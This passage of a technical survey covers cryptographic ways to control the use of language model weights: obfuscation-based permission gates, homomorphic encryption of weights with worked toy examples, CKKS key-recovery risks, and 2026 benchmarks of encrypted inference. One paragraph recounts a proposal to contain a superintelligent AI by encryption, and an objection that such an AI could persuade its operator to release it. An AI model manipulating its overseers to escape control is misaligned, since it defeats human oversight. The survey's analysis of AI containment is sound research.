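Boyle and colleagues also proved that every indistinguishability obfuscator gives the stronger guarantee when the two circuits differ on only polynomially many inputs, meaning their number grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter.

The proof is a binary search. It starts with two circuits that differ on a single unknown n-bit input and an attacker who can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The search builds a hybrid circuit that behaves like the first circuit on the lower half of all inputs and like the second on the upper half. Because the differing input lies in only one half, the hybrid computes the same function as one of the originals, and iO makes the obfuscated versions of those two indistinguishable. The attacker must therefore be able to tell the hybrid from the other original. Running the attacker on many samples shows which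 original that is, and so which half contains the differing input. Repeating this for n rounds finds the input. So if nobody can find a differing input, nobody can tell the obfuscated circuits apart.

With d differing inputs, the attacker's advantage ε may split between the halves, so the search follows every branch on which the advantage stays high enough. Some branch always keeps an advantage of roughly ε/d, which is large enough to measure if d is polynomial. If d grows faster, each input may contribute only a negligible advantage, which the search cannot detect.

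The same boundary appears elsewhere in cryptography. In *Poly-Many Hardcore Bits for Any One-Way Function*, Bellare, Stepanovs and Tessaro take a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse and extract bits from its input. These bits look random to someone who sees only the function's output. They assume iO when each output comes from at most polynomially many inputs, and a form of differing-inputs obfuscation when an output may come from more.

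### A model with four prompts

A simple example is a "model" that is a lookup table with four answers. It returns 7, 2, 9 and 4 for the prompts 00, 01, 10 and 11, and Noise always returns 0. Each token is 128 bits long, and exactly one token is valid for each prompt. The gated circuit A therefore has 2¹³⁰ possible inputs and returns a nonzero answer for four of them. The table compares A with other circuits, padded to the same size, from the viewpoint of an attacker who has no tokens.

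| Circuit compared with A | Inputs on which it differs from A | Can the attacker tell the obfuscated versions apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the answer first, then multiplies it by 1 if the token is valid and by 0 if not | None | No, by the definition of iO |
| Returns 3 instead of 9 for prompt 10 | One | No, by the theorem of Boyle and colleagues |
| Always returns 0 | Four | No, by the same theorem |
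| Returns the stored answer whatever the token | All except four | Yes, by trying any token at all |

If the owner issues the token for prompt 10, its holder sees the answer 9 and can rule out the circuits that return 3 or 0 for that prompt. The other three answers stay hidden, because A still looks like a circuit that returns 9 for prompt 10 with its token and 0 otherwise. The two circuits differ on three inputs, and finding any of them requires forging a token.

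iO locks this model, but the owner doesn't need iO to do it. The owner can get the same protection with ordinary encryption by encrypting the four answers under four separate keys and handing out the keys as tokens. This works for any model whose useful answers the owner can list, and the gated and always-noise circuits differ on few enough inputs only for such models.

A language model is far outside this range. C and N differ on at least as many inputs as there are prompts with useful answers, and there are around 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (about 17,000 bits). Many signature schemes also accept a huge number of signatures on the same message, so with these schemes C and N differ on too many inputs even when there is only one prompt.

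### Evidence against the general form

*On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2014), gives strong reasons to doubt an assumption an owner could make, that a differing-inputs obfuscator exists for all circuits. Its argument uses circuits with the same structure as the permission gate. Each circuit C_b contains a verification key and a bit b. It returns b when given a message and a valid signature on it, and 0 otherwise. C₀ therefore always returns 0, and C₁ is a gate around a trivial model that always answers 1. Finding an input on which C₀ and C₁ differ means forging a signature.

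The auxiliary information is another obfuscated program, C*, which contains the private signing key. It takes any circuit as input, hashes it, signs the hash, runs the circuit on the hash and signature, and returns the resulting bit. An attacker who feeds an obfuscated C_b to C* gets b back every time, however good the obfuscator. The attacker only needs to run the code, as in Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof.

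For this to count against differing-inputs obfuscation, C* must not help anyone find a valid signature. Garg and colleagues proved this for attackers who can only query C*. Each query reveals one bit about the signature on a new message, which is too little to reconstruct any signature. An attacker who obtains a valid signature with probability ε after q queries could be turned into a forger who succeeds with probability about ε/2q. But the attacker has the code of C* and can do more than query it. Garg and colleagues therefore conjecture that some obfuscator hides every signature inside C*.

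If the conjecture is true, no general differing-inputs obfuscator exists. Its proposers acknowledge that they cannot prove whether the conjecture or the existence of such an obfuscator is false, but they knew of no attack on the conjecture, and one would be easy to check if found. They had the obfuscators of 2013 in mind, and the assumption behind the first of those has since failed. However, the conjecture needs only some obfuscator that works for C*. Limiting the length of the auxiliary information does not remove the conflict between the conjecture and general differing-inputs obfuscation if a similar obfuscator exists for programs that accept inputs of any length.

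Replacing obfuscation with a form of encryption faces the same obstacle. In functional witness encryption, anyone who knows a solution w to a stated problem can recover f(m, w) from an encrypted message m. For a locked model, m is the weights and w is a prompt with its token. But Boyle and colleagues proved that general functional witness encryption exists if and only if extractability obfuscation does. The conjecture also rules out extractable witness encryption, the simpler version that releases m itself.

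The result has much less bearing on any particular locked model. The attack requires C*, a program with the signing key inside, which an owner has no reason to publish. Even with C*, the attacker in this example learns only which of two circuits the owner obfuscated, which is far less than a working copy of a language model. Garg and colleagues accept that differing-inputs security, and even virtual black-box security, may hold in specific cases. Each application would then need its own assumption and justification, which they regard as contrary to the aim of building many systems on a few general assumptions.

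Other researchers looked for general definitions that avoid the attack. *Public-Coin Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Its Applications* (2015) introduced a weaker variant, in which finding a differing input must be hard even for someone who sees all the random choices behind the circuits and the auxiliary information. This prevents a program like C* from concealing a signing key, but it also excludes a permission gate with an ordinary key pair, because the random choices that produce the pair reveal the private key, which lets anyone sign. The lockable programs that Wichs and Zirdelis studied in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* do not help either, because a gate's output depends on the prompt.

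### Removing the weights by puncturing

Sahai and Waters introduced a technique in 2013 that could turn C into a program without weights through a series of small changes, using only iO and standard components. Each change either leaves the function unchanged or swaps one random-looking string for another.

The signature scheme has to change first. Let F be a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key K. Let G be a generator that stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that still look random. The token for prompt x is F_K(x), and the program accepts a token p if G(p) = G(F_K(x)). For a prompt z whose token the attacker does not have, the proof makes four changes:

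1. Replace K inside the program with a punctured key, which computes F_K everywhere except at z, and store the value y = G(F_K(z)) separately. The function is the same, so iO hides the change.
2. Compute y from a fresh random string instead of F_K(z). The punctured key gives no hint of F_K(z), so the attacker cannot notice.
3. Replace y with a random string of 2λ bits, which looks no different from an output of G. At most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings are outputs of G, so almost certainly no token opens z any longer.
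4. Have the program return noise for z whatever the token. No token worked anyway, so the function is unchanged and iO hides this change too.

Closing a single prompt z protects very little, because the program still holds the weights and will answer z with a comma added. The proof has to close every unauthorised prompt before the program contains only the authorised answers. The attacker's small chances of noticing a change add up over about 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ rounds, so the chance in each round must be far below one in 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. If the strength of the components grows like 2^√λ, λ must be about 289 million bits. The simplest version of the proof also requires the attacker to choose the authorised prompts before the owner publishes the program.

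Computing tokens from a 256-bit fingerprint reduces the number of rounds to 2²⁵⁶, because each round closes every prompt with a given fingerprint. This works until the owner issues a token, which also opens the vast number of other prompts with the same fingerprint. Nobody can find those prompts, but the program must still keep the weights to answer them. Removing the weights would change the program's outputs on those prompts, and iO does not cover programs whose outputs differ, even on inputs that nobody can find.

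### A repair with a different construction

Functional encryption can avoid the exponential number of rounds. According to Boyle and colleagues, the team that proposed the 2013 iO candidate used iO to build a functional encryption scheme. The scheme guarantees that an attacker cannot tell which of two messages the owner encrypted, as long as every function key the attacker holds gives the same result on both. The owner encrypts the weights once and publishes the ciphertext. The token for an input x is the key for the function "run the model on x".

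To prove that this resists extraction, a designer needs a second message that contains no weights but still gives the right answer for every authorised prompt. A standard trick is to add a string of random-looking bits to each token, which the function ignores when the message contains weights. In the proof, that string becomes the answer M(x) encrypted under a secret key, and the second message contains only that key and an instruction to decrypt the string. Both messages give M(x) for every token issued, so the attacker cannot tell them apart. The second message reveals only the authorised answers, so the first cannot help the attacker extract M either. This holds even if the attacker chooses prompts after publication. No lock can remove the remaining risk that someone learns the model from its answers.

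Besides iO, the repaired scheme needs public-key encryption and a way of proving that two ciphertexts hold the same message without revealing it. In this simple form, the owner also sees each prompt, whereas the original design shows the owner only a fingerprint. In the 2013 scheme, a function key is an obfuscated program that decrypts the message and evaluates the function, so every permission token would contain an obfuscated program that runs the entire model.

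### What the theorem can support

Cheng and colleagues anticipate complaints about practicality by describing iO as "a sufficiency anchor, not as a practical prescription", meaning that the theorem is intended to show that their target is attainable in principle. This is a fair reply to objections about running times or file sizes, but it does not repair the extraction argument, because a claim of possibility still needs a valid proof. The claim does hold if functional encryption replaces the published circuit. In that case, if iO and standard public-key tools exist, so does a permission-gated model that reveals only its authorised answers.

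Cheng and colleagues also take the theorem as support for verifier entanglement as a practical substitute for iO. It gives much weaker support here, because every step of the repaired proof relies on an obfuscator that meets the exact definition of iO, and a check entangled by hand with a model's arithmetic does not meet it. Such a design needs separate evidence that attackers cannot separate the check from the arithmetic.

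## Running a model whose weights stay encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted numbers without the key. An owner can therefore encrypt a model's weights, publish the encrypted file and keep the key, and users can run the model without ever seeing a readable weight. The result is also encrypted, however, and only the key holder can read it, whereas an obfuscated lock would let the user read each authorised answer as soon as the program finished. The advantage of FHE is that it already works on real language models, though very slowly.

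### A toy scheme

In 2010 van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published an FHE scheme that needs only whole numbers and remainders. In a miniature version of it, the secret key is p = 10,007 and messages are numbers from 0 to 15, with arithmetic that wraps round at 16. To encrypt a message m, pick a small random r and a random q, and compute

c = m + 16r + qp.

To decrypt, divide c by p and keep the remainder, then divide that by 16 and keep the remainder again. Suppose the model consists of a single weight, 3, and the user's input is 4:

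1. With r = 2 and q = 5, the weight becomes 3 + 32 + 50,035 = 50,070.
2. With r = 1 and q = 7, the input becomes 4 + 16 + 70,049 = 70,069.
3. The user multiplies the two ciphertexts and gets 3,508,354,830.
4. The owner divides this by 10,007, which leaves 700, and divides 700 by 16, which leaves 12. This is 3 × 4.

The user did the multiplication without knowing p or the weight. This works because taking the remainder after division by p removes every multiple of p. The weight's ciphertext leaves 35 and the input's leaves 20, so their product leaves 35 × 20 = 700. Since 35 and 20 differ from 3 and 4 only by multiples of 16, dividing 700 by 16 leaves 12, which is 3 × 4. Addition works in the same way. The sum of the two ciphertexts leaves 55 after division by p, and dividing 55 by 16 leaves 7, which is 3 + 4.

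The random term 16r keeps the key safe. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone could find p as the greatest common divisor of a few of them. With it, an attacker has only near-multiples, and nobody knows an efficient way to find p from those when the numbers are very large. (In the miniature version, an attacker can simply try every p.)

The owner can also let other people encrypt messages by publishing some encryptions of 0. One of these is 16 + 3p = 30,037. Adding 4 gives 30,041, which decrypts to 4. A real public key contains many such numbers, and the user adds a random selection of them to the message.

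### Noise and bootstrapping

The random part of a ciphertext is called noise, and it grows during the computation. If the user multiplies the product above by the encrypted weight once more, the remainder should be 700 × 35 = 24,500. But this is larger than p = 10,007, so dividing by p leaves 4,486, which decrypts to 6. The correct answer is 4, because 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 and 36 leaves 4 when divided by 16.

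A longer key delays the failure only slightly. Multiplying two equally noisy ciphertexts roughly doubles the number of digits in the noise. Starting from noise of 35, a 1,000-bit p allows seven successive rounds of multiplication and a 2,000-bit p allows eight, but a language model needs hundreds.

In 2009, Craig Gentry found a way around the limit, called bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a computation, so it can run on encrypted data. The owner publishes the secret key in encrypted form. When a ciphertext gets too noisy, the user decrypts it using the encrypted key and gets a new encryption of the same message. The noise in the new ciphertext comes only from the decryption procedure, so if that procedure is short enough, there is room for further multiplications. The owner has to assume that encrypting a key under itself is safe, a conjecture of the same kind that Gay and Pass use for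 obfuscation. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, call bootstrapping the main bottleneck in general computation on encrypted data.

### How CKKS handles real numbers

Most encrypted language-model systems use CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. CKKS lets the noise mix with the message and treats it as a rounding error, which neural networks tolerate well, whereas the toy scheme keeps the two apart so that decryption is exact. According to Li and Micciancio, errors grow much more slowly with the CKKS approach, so the user can compute for longer before bootstrapping.

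A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁) with very large coefficients, and the secret key is another polynomial, s. They satisfy

c₀ + c₁·s = Δ·m + e (mod Q),

where m is the encoded message, Δ a scaling factor, e a small error and Q a large modulus. The security of the scheme depends on a version of LWE that uses polynomials. No efficient quantum attack on it is known.

One ciphertext holds a list of numbers in positions called slots. A ciphertext made of polynomials with 65,536 coefficients has 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once.

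CKKS stores each number as a multiple of 1/Δ. With Δ = 1,000, it might store 1.5 as 1,502 and 0.2 as 199, each with a small error. Their product, 298,898, has a scale of a million, so the user divides it by 1,000 to return to the usual scale. This leaves 299, which represents 0.299 instead of 0.3. The division, called rescaling, also shrinks the modulus Q, so a ciphertext can be multiplied only a fixed number of times before bootstrapping has to restore Q.

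Slots do not interact on their own, but a matrix multiplication has to add numbers from different slots. The user does this with rotations, which shift the whole list along. To combine the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) with the inputs (5, 6, 7, 8), the user multiplies slot by slot and gets (5, 12, 21, 32). Rotating this list by two places and adding the result to the unrotated list gives (26, 44, 26, 44). Rotating that by one place and adding again gives 70, the sum of the four products, in every slot. For a list of 4,096 numbers, twelve rotations are enough.

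Rotating a ciphertext also changes the key that decrypts it, and multiplying two ciphertexts introduces a term in s². The owner therefore publishes evaluation keys, which are encryptions of s² and of rotated versions of s. The user can use these keys to convert a ciphertext back to one that s decrypts, but not to decrypt anything.

### Replacing softmax and normalisation

CKKS can add and multiply but cannot directly divide, take roots or compute exponentials, all of which language models require. Softmax uses exponentials and a division to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model at a steady size by dividing them by their typical magnitude, which requires a square root.

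The usual solution is to replace such functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. A polynomial can be accurate over a limited range but useless outside it. For example, the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is close to 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 for small x. The polynomial is correct to three decimal places at x = 1, but at x = 5 it gives 5.66 instead of 0.99.

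Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a complete 8-billion-parameter model from Meta in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. They measured the range of inputs that each function received on ordinary text and fitted polynomials that minimized the worst-case error over that range. By the bound they used, the polynomial degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the range. For softmax, they combined the polynomials with a doubling method. They first halved the scores several times so that the exponential had to be accurate only over a narrow range, then undid each halving by squaring the outputs and rescaling them to add up to one.

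A few extreme values widen the range for every slot. Some come from special tokens at the start of the text, and Fan and colleagues confine these to a fixed opening whose effect they compute in advance. Others appear in the same few positions in many layers, so the researchers adjust the model's weights beforehand to spread these values over many positions. Typical ranges matched across the two text collections they compared, but some layers deviated, so they added safety margins. A prompt that still produces values outside a range can turn the answer into nonsense. If the owner holds the key, the user cannot see this until the owner decrypts the result.

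### Two places to keep the key

Fan and colleagues use FHE to protect the user's prompt. The user holds the key and sends an encrypted prompt to a server. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer. It has the weights in readable form, and the threat model treats them as public. This arrangement is called private inference. *Private AI* (Lauter, 2021) traces it to the 2016 CryptoNets paper, the first to compute a neural network's predictions on homomorphically encrypted data.

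Weight control reverses the roles in private inference, so the model's owner holds the key and the weights are stored on the user's machine as ciphertexts. Intel's research tool announcement, *HE-Transformer for nGraph*, advertises both uses, which rely on the same arithmetic. But a system built for private inference does not protect the weights, and its running time does not apply to weight control.

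In private inference, most of the work is multiplying encrypted activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) by unencrypted weights. Only the attention step, which relates the words of the text to each other, multiplies two ciphertexts. With encrypted weights, the first layer can take little compute, because the user knows the prompt and can pick out the encrypted rows for its tokens. After that the activations are encrypted too, so every weight multiplication involves two ciphertexts, which is slower and requires the evaluation keys. The file must also store every weight as part of a ciphertext.

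### Trask's encrypted network

Andrew Trask (2017) proposed the second arrangement in the tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* Trask encrypted the network and left the data readable, whereas the usual approach was to encrypt the data. A company would encrypt a partly trained network and send it to a data holder, who would train it further without being able to use it. The company would then decrypt the result, encrypt it again under a new key and send it to the next data holder. This would let the company keep control of the network while the data stayed with its holders.

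Trask demonstrated the idea by training a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, replacing the sigmoid with the first few terms of its series expansion. The network processed about two reviews a second and reached 75.6 per cent training accuracy after 1,042 reviews. Trask called the simple encryption scheme it used "possibly less secure" than the alternatives. The program also decrypted each prediction to show progress, so it held both the key and the encrypted network. The experiment therefore showed that a network can be trained while its weights are encrypted, but it did not test whether the weights were safe from the person running the program.

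Trask also hoped to contain a superintelligent AI this way, since its predictions would be unreadable until someone with the key chose to decrypt them. A commenter on *Building Safe A.I*, a post on the forum LessWrong linking to the tutorial, objected that such a system could talk its operator into letting it out. Encryption would not prevent this, because the operator could still be persuaded by the outputs they chose to decrypt.

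### The construction in OML

In *OML*, Cheng and colleagues turn the arrangement into a licensing scheme, which they set out as Algorithm 4:

1. The owner generates a public key and a secret key, and publishes only the public one.
2. The owner rewrites the model as additions and multiplications, with polynomials in place of the other functions. If the FHE scheme handles only whole numbers, the owner also rounds the weights.
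3. The owner encrypts the weights and publishes them together with the rewritten model.
4. The user runs the model on a prompt x and gets an encrypted answer.
5. The owner decrypts the answer only if the user presents a valid permission token for x.

No check on the user's machine controls whether they get an answer, so they have no check to delete. If the encryption is secure, the user can learn nothing about the weights from the downloaded file alone. They can still see the architecture, because they have to know which operations to perform.

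The construction does not quite meet *OML*'s own definition, because the distributed program returns a ciphertext whether or not the user has a token, and the owner's decryption service produces the answer. The owner could do without the token by deciding whether to approve each request at decryption, but the token is useful if one party approves requests and another decrypts. The decrypting party also needs to verify that the ciphertext came from running the model on x, but the algorithm makes proof of this optional.

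The appendix of the same paper describes a different flow, in which the owner also keeps the encryption key private and the permission for x is the encrypted prompt itself. The user sends the readable prompt to the owner, receives the encrypted version, runs the model on it and returns the result for decryption. The user therefore contacts the owner twice instead of once (not counting the request for a token in Algorithm 4), and the owner sees every prompt. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the loss of privacy and suggest that the owner could encrypt prompts inside protected hardware.

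With FHE, requiring the owner to encrypt each prompt does little to control use, because the user can run the model on an unencrypted prompt. In the toy scheme, the plain number 4 behaves like a noiseless encryption of 4. Multiplying the encrypted weight by it gives 50,070 × 4 = 200,280, and decrypting that leaves 140 and then 12, the right answer. CKKS also accepts unencrypted inputs, and Trask's network ran on them. A user can therefore compute a valid encrypted answer without contacting the owner about the prompt. The intermediate form of release that Casper and colleagues describe, in which only the developer can encrypt inputs, has the same weakness if the developer builds it with FHE. In all these designs, the owner controls use through decryption.

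### The owner's part in every answer

Only the owner can decrypt the model's output, so the owner has to stay online for as long as anyone uses the model. If the owner goes out of business or retires the model, the user's copy will produce only encrypted output that the user can't read.

The user depends on the owner even more when generating text. If the user chooses each token from the decrypted scores of all possible next tokens, the owner must decrypt those scores after every pass, as often as if each pass needed separate permission. To avoid this, the user can choose tokens under encryption and have only the finished answer decrypted. But finding the largest of 130,000 encrypted scores requires many comparisons, which CKKS again has to approximate with polynomials. The user also does not know which token was chosen, so they cannot look up its row of weights for the next pass and must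 instead combine the whole table of rows with an encrypted selector.

Decryption also shows the owner the answer, unless the user masks it. In the toy scheme, the user can add a random number, say 9, to the encrypted result. The owner then decrypts 12 + 9, which wraps round to 5, and the user subtracts 9 to get back to 12. The owner can't work out the answer from the 5 alone.

But the owner has the key and can look at the noise. The first remainder is 709, and the owner knows that the weight contributed a factor of 35. The mask is between 0 and 15, and the only multiple of 35 between 694 and 709 is 700, so the mask was 9 and the answer was 12. Dividing 700 by 35 gives 20, which also reveals the input, 4. To prevent this, the user must also add a large random multiple of 16, such as 4,800, to hide the old noise under new noise. This leaves less room for the computation. It also hides the answer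 from the owner, so an owner who wants to screen answers for harmful content has to forbid masking.

### Comparison with a hosted service

Encrypted weights can be compared with an ordinary hosted service and with private inference on the owner's server:

| | Hosted service | Private inference | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Owner | Owner | User |
| Who holds the FHE key | There is none | User | Owner |
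| Does the owner see the prompt? | Yes | No | No in Algorithm 4, yes in the appendix |
| Does the owner see the answer? | Yes | No | Yes, unless the user masks it |
| Is the owner needed for every answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compared with a hosted service, the user gets some privacy and a copy of the model that the owner cannot secretly replace. The main benefit to the owner is not having to run the model. Decrypting a result takes about the same amount of work no matter how long the computation that produced it took, so one small server could support many users.

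At present, this saving isn't worth the extra computation. Cheng and colleagues put the overhead of FHE at a thousand to a hundred thousand times the ordinary computation. The user would do all that work to spare the owner a single ordinary pass, and paying the owner to run it would be far cheaper. Users who mainly want privacy are better off with private inference, which hides both prompt and answer without masking and takes less computation because it multiplies by readable weights instead of encrypted ones. The owner can still refuse any request, and the weights never leave the owner's server.

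Encrypted weights are more useful when nobody should hold the model in readable form while it runs. An owner could rent computers from a company it does not trust, and a thief who broke into them would find only ciphertexts. The same protection would suit the shared governance that Reuel and colleagues discuss, with the key split among the parties. The other two arrangements do not provide this protection because both keep readable weights on a server.

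### When decrypted answers reveal the key

CKKS has a weakness that matters especially when the owner decrypts results for a user. Cryptographers normally test encryption with a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to guess which. CKKS passes this test under standard assumptions, but the attacker in the game never sees a decrypted result. With an exact scheme, seeing the result would not help, because an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can already work it out. A decrypted CKKS result also contains the error e, which the attacker could not have worked out.

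Li and Micciancio showed that a user can recover the key if the owner releases the decrypted value at full precision. In the equation c₀ + c₁·s = Δ·m + e, the user already has c₀ and c₁, and can reconstruct the whole right-hand side, including the error e, from the decrypted value. This leaves an LWE problem without errors, so the user can solve for s with ordinary algebra.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five open-source implementations of CKKS (HEAAN, RNS-HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib), using simple computations such as averages, variances and approximations of the exponential function. The attack recovered keys from all five within seconds, even at high security settings. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and the fault was in the security definition. Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that pool encrypted patient records. A researcher who receives one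 legitimate statistic could use it to find the key and read every record.

In private inference, users who don't share their answers are safe, because the only people who see the answers already hold the key. In weight control, the user has the ciphertexts, chooses the computation and receives the decrypted result, as the attacker does in the hospital example. Without a countermeasure, a customer could use a few paid answers to find the key and decrypt the entire model.

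The countermeasure is to add fresh random noise to each result before releasing it. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) proves that noise from a bell-shaped distribution works if the owner scales it to the largest error the computation could have produced. The scheme then loses at most 8 bits of security, which makes an attack at most 256 times easier. Scaling the noise to the actual error in each ciphertext would sacrifice less precision, but Li and colleagues found attacks on that version.

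The standard security level of 128 bits requires about 75 bits of noise, or about 45 under a more relaxed measure that Li and colleagues propose. A result accurate to 12 bits then needs roughly 87 bits of precision, or 57 under the relaxed measure. This requirement applies only to the final ciphertext, because the owner never decrypts the intermediate ones. Li and colleagues also show that much less noise would leave the scheme open to attack.

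The size of the noise must also grow with the square root of the number of released results, because the bound on the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to that number. If the owner decrypts every token separately, releasing a million answers of 500 tokens each requires about 14 more bits of noise than releasing a single token.

*Making CKKS More Secure*, by the developers of the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, describes rounding as an alternative. The owner cuts off the digits that the error could have affected and releases the rest. The abstract of a talk listed on Meetup claims that a version of CKKS with such rounding is secure and loses little efficiency. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) still saw "a lot of confusion" about how to set CKKS up securely for a given application.

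For a language model, the owner could go further and release only the chosen token instead of the scores. This reveals far less about the error, but it still reveals some information, because the error decides the choice when two tokens are almost tied. Switching to an exact FHE scheme does not automatically solve the problem either, because most fast implementations accept a small but noticeable chance of a wrong decryption, and attackers have used such failures to recover keys.

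## The cost of homomorphic encryption for language models

By the end of 2026, several teams had run complete 8-billion-parameter models under FHE. A 128-token prompt took between about 20 seconds and half an hour, depending on the software and hardware, and the fastest system generated about two tokens a second. All of these systems encrypt the user's prompt and compute with readable weights, so the timings are for private inference. Running the same model with encrypted weights would need more computation and much more storage, so the timings are a rough lower limit for an owner who wants to distribute encrypted weights.

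### Processing the prompt

A language model answers in two stages. The first, called prefill, processes all the tokens of the prompt together in one pass through the model. The second, called decoding, produces one new token with each further pass. Most teams working on encrypted models have concentrated on prefill.

Fan and colleagues' system, THEMIS, ran Llama-3-8B on an encrypted 128-token prompt using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The pass through all 32 layers took 366.4 seconds and used up to 58.9 GiB of memory. This excludes the user's share of the work, such as encrypting the prompt. Fan and colleagues also adapted the method of an earlier system, THOR, to the same model and chip, and that version took 1,651.9 seconds.

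Encoding the weights was the main bottleneck in the THOR version's matrix multiplications. Before a server can multiply a ciphertext by unencrypted weights, it has to turn those weights into a polynomial with very large coefficients. THEMIS arranges the data so the server can use one encoded polynomial for several ciphertexts.

*TurboFHE* (Honghui You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took only 94.5 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens and two public ones. It is a compiler that decides how to divide an encrypted computation among several GPUs. The computation itself follows Sylph, a system from Stehlé (of the company CryptoLab) and colleagues (2026). THEMIS and Sylph lay out their data differently, so the gap between 366.4 and 94.5 seconds does not measure the effect of the compiler alone.

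TurboFHE took 25.3 seconds per prompt on eight H100s, compared with 94.5 seconds on one. Because the speedup was less than fourfold, the total GPU time per prompt rose from 94.5 to 202 seconds. The bootstraps inside softmax and normalisation have to run one after another, which makes that part of the work hard to divide among chips. Splitting the large matrix products more finely adds work and increases traffic between the chips.

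Long prompts are harder still to process under encryption. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies BERT-Base, a model of about 110 million weights that analyses text and does not generate it. For a 2,048-token input, the model's encoded weights take up more than 700 GB and its encrypted activations another 110 GB. Sending the activations for 1,024 tokens from one GPU to another takes about 1.3 GB of traffic, compared with 2 MB unencrypted. In one test, a standard way of splitting the work over two GPUs made it 2.25 times slower. The paper's system, AEGIS, avoids much of this traffic and ran 3.86 times as fast on four GPUs as on one.

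Stehlé and colleagues handle thousands of input tokens by encrypting only some of them, such as a sensitive question that follows a harmless document. This does not help with weight control, because encrypted weights make the activations encrypted even when the input tokens are not.

### Generating the answer

During decoding, a model keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, so each pass has to process only the newest token. Earlier encrypted systems made poor use of this because a ciphertext typically has 16,384 or 32,768 slots, but the activations for one token fill only about 1,000 to 8,000 of them. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the spare slots with interleaved copies of the same activations, which greatly reduces the number of rotations. It also adds each new token to an encrypted cache with almost no extra computation. On ordinary processors,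 Cachemir was 67 times as fast as THOR, and with a GPU it generated each Llama-3-8B token in less than 100 seconds. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours.

On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, a chat assistant that it calls the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the assistant runs Llama 3.1 8B with CKKS on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It also chooses each next token under encryption, so the server can produce a whole answer without sending anything back for decryption partway through. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, citing WIRED, reports that Bel-0 produces about two words a second, compared with 140 for an ordinary model, and costs more than 600 times as much.

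The cost figure probably understates Bel-0's relative cost. A 70-fold slowdown on eight GPUs comes to 560 times the GPU time, which is roughly the result of comparing Bel-0 with one ordinary GPU serving one user. Ordinary GPUs usually serve many users at once. If one handled 50 users at full speed while Bel-0 handled one, each answer from Bel-0 would cost about 30,000 times as much. Counting a word as a token, a 500-token answer from Bel-0 takes 250 seconds and costs about $2.20 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU per hour.

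The public version of Bel-0 does not yet keep questions private. Creating a set of keys takes an hour, so according to Clubic all visitors share one set. Belfort stores that set and can read the conversations, and it warns people on its website not to enter real sensitive data. The time needed to create keys would matter less for weight control, because the owner would create one set and send the same evaluation keys to every user. But those keys are large. Gong and colleagues count 20.45 GB for BERT-Base with a 128-token input.

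### How large the overhead is

Cheng and colleagues estimated that FHE has an overhead of a thousand to a hundred thousand times. To compare the 2026 timings with this range, we need to estimate how long an ordinary run takes. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second, so it needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights once, and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes less time. A B200 reads about 8 TB per second, so it needs at least 2 milliseconds. Ordinary software is not quite this fast, so the ratios in the last column are somewhat too high. All the runs use the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 or 3.1 with readable weights.

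| System | Work done | GPUs | Time | GPU time compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's method, adapted by Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 1,651.9 s | 350,000 times |
| THEMIS | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s | 77,000 times |
| TurboFHE | 128 encrypted and 2 public tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | 20,000 times |
| TurboFHE | 128 encrypted and 2 public tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | 42,000 times |
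| Bel-0 | One token of output | Eight B200s | About 0.5 s | 2,000 times |

THEMIS and TurboFHE fall in the upper part of the range that Cheng and colleagues give. Bel-0 is near the bottom, but it processes one token per pass, which involves far less encrypted data than a 128-token prompt. TurboFHE on one H100 would need an ε_overhead of about 20,000 to meet the overhead condition in *OML*'s definition of a permission-gated model.

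Language models are quickly getting faster to run under homomorphic encryption, even when the model and chip stay the same. THOR reported running BERT-Base in 602 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. TurboFHE ran THOR's method in 24.6 seconds on the same type of chip, with the same data layout, polynomials and encryption settings. The 24-fold speedup came from better software. TurboFHE generates faster code for the chip and removes redundant work, for instance by letting several rotations of the same ciphertext share some of their steps.

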